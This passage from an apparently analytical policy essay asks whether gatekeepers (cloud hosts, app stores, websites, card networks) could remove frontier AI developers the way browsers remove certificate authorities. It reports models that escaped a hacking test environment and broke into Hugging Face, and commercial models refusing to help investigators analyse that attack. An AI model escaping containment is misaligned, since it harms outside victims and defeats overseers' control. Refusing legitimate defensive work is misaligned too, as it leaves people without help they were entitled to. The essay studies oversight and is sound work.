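Gillian Hadfield, whose work on licensed regulators influenced Ball's plan, would give the government a larger role. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents. For the model register, developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of, but the model would not have to pass any test.

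Businesses that buy AI services would enforce the register, because they would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. The government could suspend a model's registration if it discovered a serious danger. Customers' software might check the register each time it called the model, so a suspension could take effect very quickly.

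This proposal would work much like a root store, because software would automatically check a list and refuse whatever was not on it. Amazon could use a similar register of agents to find out who was responsible for an agent, but the register alone wouldn't oblige Amazon to admit the agent. The government would not be competing with the companies it suspended, and they could presumably challenge a suspension in court. The proposal needs a law, though, and a private system can easily become established first, as Utah's plan for state-licensed CAs shows.

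### Signing models

Signatures can also protect AI models that people download. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who uploaded malware to Hugging Face as models or imitated well-known publishers there. Researchers have also found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, which could have let attackers upload models under other people's names.

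Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, a system for open-source software partly inspired by Certificate Transparency. The publisher creates a temporary key, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate linking the key to an account the publisher controls. The publisher signs the model, and a public log records the signature. Users can check that they have the same version as everyone else, and publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

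A valid signature doesn't mean that a model is safe, since a publisher can sign a dangerous one. Publishers also have little reason to sign their models. Hugging Face offered a simpler form of signing, but fewer than 2 per cent of its models used it. Maven Central, a major library of Java software, requires signatures from everyone who publishes there. Hugging Face could also require them, just as Chrome required CAs to log their certificates.

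### Removal from app stores

Apple and Google publish rules for the apps they accept, and can remove an app that breaks them. Developers can appeal, but the same company decides the appeal. In January 2021, both companies removed the social network Parler for failing to control posts that encouraged violence. Apple had given it 24 hours to produce a plan for improvement, and let it return that spring after it changed how it moderated posts.

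The stores could treat an AI agent the same way if, for example, it repeatedly bought things without permission. But Apple and Google both make AI assistants, so a developer could reasonably suspect them of favouring their own. People could also still use the agent outside its app.

### Which gatekeepers resemble a root program?

| System | Who decides | Published rule | Appeal | Does the decider compete with those it refuses? |
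|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified bots | Cloudflare, though sites can choose differently | Yes | Resubmission to Cloudflare | Not directly, but it is building a service for charging agents |
| Amazon's store | Amazon | Its terms of service | None outside the courts | Yes |
| PACT tokens | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Google and Microsoft, two of the backers, make AI agents |
| Payment rules | Not settled; card networks could enforce them | None yet | Not settled | Google, a developer of Verifiable Intent, makes AI agents |
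| Hadfield's registers | Government | A law would set it | Presumably the courts | No |
| Model signing | Each publisher; download sites could require it | A technical method, with no rules on safety | None needed while it is voluntary | Not while it is voluntary |
| App stores | Apple and Google | Yes | Within each company | Yes |

Cloudflare's list of Verified bots is the existing system most like a root program. Cloudflare applied a published standard to Perplexity's conduct and acted without proof that the conduct had harmed a particular person. But Cloudflare has no equivalent of Bugzilla, where outsiders could have questioned both companies and compared their figures. Its penalty is also easier to evade, because a delisted agent can try to pass as a person using a browser, while a CA that Chrome has removed can't pass as one that Chrome trusts.

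Amazon's case is mainly a commercial dispute. Amazon refused Perplexity's products before Comet came out, so it can't have based that decision on how Comet's assistant behaved in its store. Amazon later complained that the assistant would not identify itself. That complaint is closer to the concerns of a root program, and a rule requiring every shopping agent to sign its requests would address it. Amazon would be a poor judge of whether other companies follow such a rule, because it sells competing agents.

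App stores fall between the two. Apple treated Parler much as a root program treats a CA, but a decision to remove a rival's AI agent could look more like Amazon's decision. The payments forum is more like the early CA/Browser Forum. Its rules will bind the companies that run agents only if card networks or large shops refuse purchases that break them.

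## Which conditions made removal work, and whether AI developers meet them

Browser vendors could remove a CA because they controlled its access to nearly all users, gained almost nothing from its misconduct and could stop its certificates from working. No company has as much power over a frontier developer and as much independence from it. Websites and card networks come closer with AI agents, because they can refuse an agent's request before it does any harm.

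Nobody seems to have proposed root programs as a model for overseeing AI developers before. Two related works apply ideas from web security to AI, but neither addresses which developers to trust. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) discusses website certificates as one inspiration for giving AI systems identities. Futurium's *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* calls for a cryptographic check each time an AI system runs, much as a browser blocks connections to sites without a valid certificate.

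Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* comes closest. It credits the system's survival to public visibility, short-lived certificates and active enforcement, and recommends all three wherever people delegate trust, for example to software libraries or login services. It doesn't mention AI developers or explain why browser vendors were willing and able to enforce the rules. That explanation matters most in deciding whether anyone could do the same in AI.

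### Seven conditions from the certificate cases

- A gatekeeper stands between the firm and nearly all its users. Entrust could ignore volunteers on Bugzilla, but it changed course when Google commented.
- The gatekeeper gains little from the firm's misconduct. The forged DigiNotar certificates put Google's own users at risk, and the whole certificate market is tiny beside Google's other business.
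- Customers can switch cheaply. DigiCert gave Symantec's customers equivalent certificates for free.
- Software can check many of the rules. Nobody could seriously dispute that Entrust's certificates lacked a required link.
- Failures leave public evidence. Andrew Ayer found the suspicious CrossCert certificates without asking Symantec for anything.
- The gatekeeper can remove the firm in stages. Chrome's cutoff dates let websites keep their existing Entrust certificates until they expired.
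- Removal stops the harm. A forged certificate is useless against a browser that rejects it. People can override some browser warnings, but Grindal and colleagues observe that they usually follow them.

The cases can't show exactly how much each condition matters, because most CAs met nearly all of them. Some removals succeeded without one or two. Browsers removed DigiNotar almost at once, even though public logs didn't exist yet. According to Codecraft Papers, they also removed another CA, TrustCor, in 2022 over its corporate governance and possible links to intelligence services, which software can't check. Control over access and the power to stop the harm look indispensable. The other conditions mostly made removal easier to carry out or justify.

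### Frontier developers

A frontier developer can reach users by selling subscriptions on its own website, publishing apps, offering its models through several cloud companies or releasing the weights for anyone to download. If one company closes one of these routes, the developer loses some business but keeps the rest. A CA that Chrome stops trusting has no comparable alternative.

Some customers can switch models fairly easily. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim's security team asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. PostQuantum's *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* describes how the team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers and analysed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions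 within hours. Few companies have Hugging Face's skills, though. A bank that has built its customer service around one model would need to test a replacement before relying on it.

Computing capacity could be a bigger obstacle. DigiCert could take on Symantec's customers because signing another certificate costs almost nothing. A company that inherited a leading developer's customers would need enough chips to answer all their requests, and if it had too few, it might have to raise prices or turn people away.

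Evidence about developers' failures is mostly private. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the earliest one it disclosed that July dated from April. A victim may notice an intrusion without knowing whose model caused it, whereas every certificate names the CA that issued it.

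Developers fit the model better on removal in stages, because a cloud company could keep running a developer's current models and refuse to host its next one. It could also limit how much computing the developer may buy. Google kept similar flexibility with eMudhra's last root, warning that it might act sooner than planned if eMudhra broke the rules or new risks appeared.

### Agent platforms

Agent platforms meet more of the conditions, at least on websites that block them. Amazon can keep an agent out of its own store if it can recognise the agent, but it can't keep it off the rest of the web. Cloudflare can block agents on far more sites but leaves the final choice to their owners. An agent's operator would therefore lose access one site at a time, unless many sites chose to block the agent.

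Refusal usually inconveniences the user only a little. If a store refuses someone's shopping agent, they can use another agent or buy the goods themselves. Switching agents would be harder if the old one held years of preferences and saved logins.

The rules are also easier to check. A website's software can test whether an agent signs its requests, obeys robots.txt and stays within a traffic limit. The site can also restrict an agent by degrees, for instance by letting it read prices but not place orders, which prevents it from spending the customer's money there.

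Two conditions remain doubtful: that outsiders can check the evidence, and that gatekeepers are independent of the developers they oversee. Each website keeps its own records, so outsiders couldn't settle the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity over the number of disguised requests. Several of the strongest gatekeepers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offer their own agents. Card networks look more independent, because they earn fees whichever agent makes a purchase and lose customers' confidence when agents buy things without permission.

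*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers certificates for agents with useful properties, such as a willingness to cooperate with other agents. Websites could deal only with certified agents, which would reward developers for building such agents. But the paper warns that certification of companies might achieve little if many people modified and ran their own agents. If someone alters an agent and runs it on a laptop, there may be no company for a gatekeeper to refuse.

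### Who could refuse a frontier developer?

Cloud companies could do the most damage to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing, but have also invested heavily in both. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 per cent of the company. By the end of 2024 Amazon had promised to invest $8 billion in Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which in turn promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing. That month OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

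These deals make the cloud companies weaker gatekeepers, because each would lose money by refusing a developer, and the developer could turn to another supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make AI models, so a developer they refused could accuse them of trying to get rid of a competitor. A single cloud company could disrupt a developer's work for months but probably couldn't put it out of business.

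Google has more conflicting roles than anyone else. It develops Gemini, rents out computers, designs AI chips, owns part of Anthropic, runs Android's app store and makes the browser that many agents work in. It also helped found the planned Standards Authority. In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's chips. If Google cut Anthropic off after a safety failure, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment, but it would also weaken a rival. Outsiders would have reason to doubt Google's motives whatever it decided. Google also has a conflict of interest when it judges CAs, but a much smaller one.

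Chip suppliers are no more independent. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, since everyone who runs one needs chips. In July 2026 it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, Hugging Face and dozens of other partners. According to PostQuantum, the alliance is based on the belief that defenders need powerful open models as well as closed ones. There are good arguments for that view, but Nvidia's support for it makes the company unlikely to enforce limits on releasing weights.

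Among the app stores, Apple's has the fewest ties to AI developers, but in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini. Apple could still remove a small developer's app without much trouble, but punishing Google would be much more awkward because Google's technology runs Apple's own assistant.

A large buyer can write audits and incident reports into its contracts without a new law. The US government is the obvious candidate, but it may want things from developers that conflict with safety. In February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The government used its buying power to punish a developer for keeping restrictions,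 which is close to the opposite of what a root program does.

Insurers have a direct reason to prevent harm because they have to pay for it. But Thomas notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, half the damage threshold for a catastrophic AI risk under California's SB 53. The government provides further cover for nuclear accidents because private insurers can't bear the largest losses. Thomas also finds that cyber insurers struggle to judge their clients because the data is proprietary and quickly goes out of date.

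Insurers could also leave the market instead of policing it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from some policies. Insurers that do offer cover could reasonably require simple precautions such as keeping logs. A rich developer could refuse and go without insurance, so these requirements would work better on businesses that use AI than on the companies that build it.

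### When is a threat of removal credible?

A simple test compares the harm that removal would prevent with the trouble it would cause. Let *H* be the harm to expect if the firm keeps its place, and *s* the share of that harm that removal would stop. Let *D* be the cost of disruption and *M* the cost to customers of moving elsewhere. Removal is worthwhile if:

*s* × *H* > *D* + *M*

Dividing the total cost by *s* gives the expected harm that would justify removal. In the table below, the numbers of certificates are real but the costs are illustrative. Replacing a certificate costs $100, or roughly an hour of work, and removing a CA stops all the harm. The model provider is imaginary and has 300,000 business customers, who would each spend $20,000 on moving and together lose another $4 billion of work during the move. Removal by its main cloud host stops only half the harm, because the provider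 keeps its models and can find other computers.

| Case | Cost of removal | Expected harm that would justify it |
|---|---:|---:|
| eMudhra's G3 root: about 30,000 certificates | $3 million | $3 million |
| Symantec, all at once: 7 million certificates | $700 million | $700 million |
| Symantec, first stage: 525,000 certificates | $53 million | $53 million |
| Model provider, all at once | $10 billion | $20 billion |
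| Model provider, next model only | $500 million | $1 billion |

eMudhra passes the test easily. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that one of its secret keys, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was the number four. Anybody could have used such a key to impersonate a bank, and one successful attack might have cost more than $3 million. The disruption was also modest. India's technology ministry called the effects on Indian websites brief and limited, according to EconoTimes, and eMudhra offered customers free replacements through partners.

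The eMudhra case is weaker evidence of deterrence. eMudhra (2026) described its exit as voluntary, and EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026) reported that the SSL/TLS business made up about 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Removal protected users, but the prospect of losing so little can't have deterred eMudhra much.

Google could credibly threaten to remove Symantec because it could do so gradually. Nobody knew of an attack that used Symantec's certificates, so Google would have struggled to justify $700 million of sudden work for website owners, even without counting the damage if users learned to ignore warnings. Gradual removal had a much lower real cost because it took more than a year, and many owners would have replaced their certificates in that time anyway.

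In the model provider's case, suppose the danger is a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. Immediate removal would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe had at least a 20 per cent chance of happening. Refusing to host the next model would be worthwhile at 1 per cent, because customers could keep using the current one. Different assumptions would change these percentages a great deal, but refusing the next model would remain easier to justify than removal as long as most of the danger came from that model.

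The test includes everyone's gains and losses, but a gatekeeper mainly considers its own. A cloud company that refused a developer would lose the developer's payments and some of the value of its shares, while most of the added safety would benefit other people. Developers could therefore doubt that the company would carry out its threat, even when doing so would be good for society. Browser vendors had less of this problem because forged certificates harmed their own users.

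The threat of removal is also more believable when removals happen regularly. Unmitigated Risk's *Safeguarding Internet Trust* calculates that browsers have removed or restricted a major CA every 1.23 years on average. If each of a dozen frontier developers faced the same rate as each of the roughly 60 CA owners, one developer would be removed or restricted about every six years, and the first would have no precedent to make the threat believable.

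### Harm that removal would not stop

AI models can do damage before their developers release them. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, the models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a software-storage program and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had arranged its tests with an outside laboratory, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between them left the test machines connected to the internet without either company noticing. An app store or a business customer could have punished the developers afterwards, but neither was in a position to stop the models from reaching their victims.

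A CA can also fail internally, as DigiNotar did, but its forged certificates are harmless until a browser accepts one. A model that escapes from a test can do harm with only an internet connection, because no browser or similar gatekeeper has to accept it first.

Cloud companies could partly address this by setting conditions for renting computers for hacking tests. They could require the precautions that PostQuantum recommends: test environments block outside connections by default, someone independent verifies the block, and software stops a test automatically when a model crosses a set limit. These conditions would not reach developers such as Google and Meta that run tests in their own data centres. A cloud company might also be unable to tell a dangerous test from ordinary computing unless the developer declared it.

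Removal is harder once a developer has released a model's weights. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and customers lose access immediately. A downloaded model keeps working, like a certificate that never expires. Anyone who has it can also change it, and Ball notes that removing a model's safeguards often takes very little computing. A download site could slow the model's spread by taking it down, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already have.

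For open weights, a gatekeeper would therefore have to act before release, whereas root programs can wait until a CA makes a mistake. Even a government test might not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by the federal AI testing centre, under which the centre could not have blocked a release and a developer could have gone ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The institute concluded that the centre's capacity to keep up would limit how well the rule worked.

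There is also no agreed test that separates a safe model from an unsafe one. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, reviewed five developers' published safety plans. MIRI argued that such a plan should estimate both the total risk to society and the chance that the developer will overlook a dangerous ability, and should stop any project whose risk exceeds its benefits. It found that the plans almost never did these things. A gatekeeper that relied on them would learn whether a developer had followed its own plan, but not how much danger was left.

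Browser vendors can't prove that a CA is safe either, and they judged Entrust on its conduct. That standard was practical because dozens of other CAs sold the same product. A gatekeeper that removed a leading AI developer on similar grounds would have to justify much more disruption.

### Narrow rules that a gatekeeper could check

The lack of a safety test is a weaker objection to rules about a developer's conduct. A gatekeeper could require developers to disclose incidents by a deadline, identify their agents and keep reliable logs, and software could check much of this.

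A disclosure deadline needs a precise trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a term like "critical safety incident" may stay vague for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents they must report. A narrower rule might cover any case in which a model under test sends data to an outside system that the developer has not approved in advance. That rule would have covered both the Hugging Face break-in and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, without anyone having to decide whether either was critical.

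The developer would still control the evidence of when it discovered the problem. An append-only log like those used for certificates could help. Monitoring software would add an encrypted record to the log whenever it raised an alert, and the developer would publish the log's top hash every day. An auditor could later decrypt the records and confirm that the developer had not deleted or backdated any. Entrust's late findings were easy to prove because the exchange was public, and the log would give an auditor comparable evidence without exposing customers' data.

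Such a log can't contain an event the monitoring missed. PostQuantum similarly argues that deadlines would not have exposed Anthropic's break-ins while the company was unaware of them. Auditors would also have to test the monitoring, for example by planting incidents.

Identity rules suit agent platforms best. A website could require every commercial agent to sign its requests, then publish how many of each operator's orders it had to cancel. Honest operators would have little reason to object, since signing would protect them from blame for other companies' agents. The rule would not catch an agent that pretended to be a person.

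A developer could follow all these rules and still release a dangerous model, so the rules would be most useful for spotting badly run companies early. Among CAs, frequent small errors were a reasonable sign of poor management, but nobody has yet shown the same for AI developers. The penalty could also be small. A cloud company might delay hosting a developer's next model until an overdue report appeared. This would disrupt customers little, so the threat would be believable.

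### Antitrust limits on refusing together

Most developers have several suppliers, so refusing to supply a developer would usually have a serious effect only if its suppliers acted together, which is the step competition law restricts most.

In the United States, a company acting alone can generally choose its customers, although a monopolist has less freedom. An agreement between competitors to shut out another company may break the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, and the victim can sue for three times its losses. Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas, a 1961 Supreme Court case, involved an arrangement much like a standards body with enforcers. A maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry association had denied it a seal of approval after tests that were not objective, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its heaters. The Court let the lawsuit go ahead.

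Procedure matters too. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, without giving either firm reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, even though a federal agency supervised it. In 1978 the Court also rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety. Good intentions alone would not protect AI companies that agreed on a boycott.

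Later decisions are less strict. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), the Court held that a buying group's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal. Courts are more suspicious if the group controls something its competitors need, as the largest cloud companies do. An AI standards body would be at less legal risk if it used objective tests, explained its decisions, allowed appeals and let each supplier decide how to respond to a failed test.

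European Union law takes a similar approach. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring benefits consumers share, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are fairly favourable to voluntary standards that companies write openly. An agreement to cut off every company that declined to adopt a standard would lose much of that protection. Article 102 can also forbid a dominant company from refusing a customer, even when it acts alone. Fines for breaking either article can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

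Browser vendors reduce this risk by making separate decisions. Grindal and colleagues explain that each vendor keeps its own root store to control the security risks in its own products. The vendors can still read one another's public reasons and reach the same conclusion, as Google and Mozilla did over Entrust. Cloud companies could likewise each publish their own conditions for hosting frontier models. But a developer refused by one company could move to another with weaker conditions, and the companies couldn't safely agree on shared conditions to prevent this.

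A law could let them cooperate. Thomas argues that brokers can set common rules through FINRA without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the arrangement into law, and that an AI version would need the same protection. Ball thinks that even directly sharing safety research could expose developers to antitrust claims, and proposes that a government or private body pass the information between them. An intermediary may be enough for sharing research, but relying on one for a joint refusal would be much riskier because the companies would still be agreeing to a boycott.
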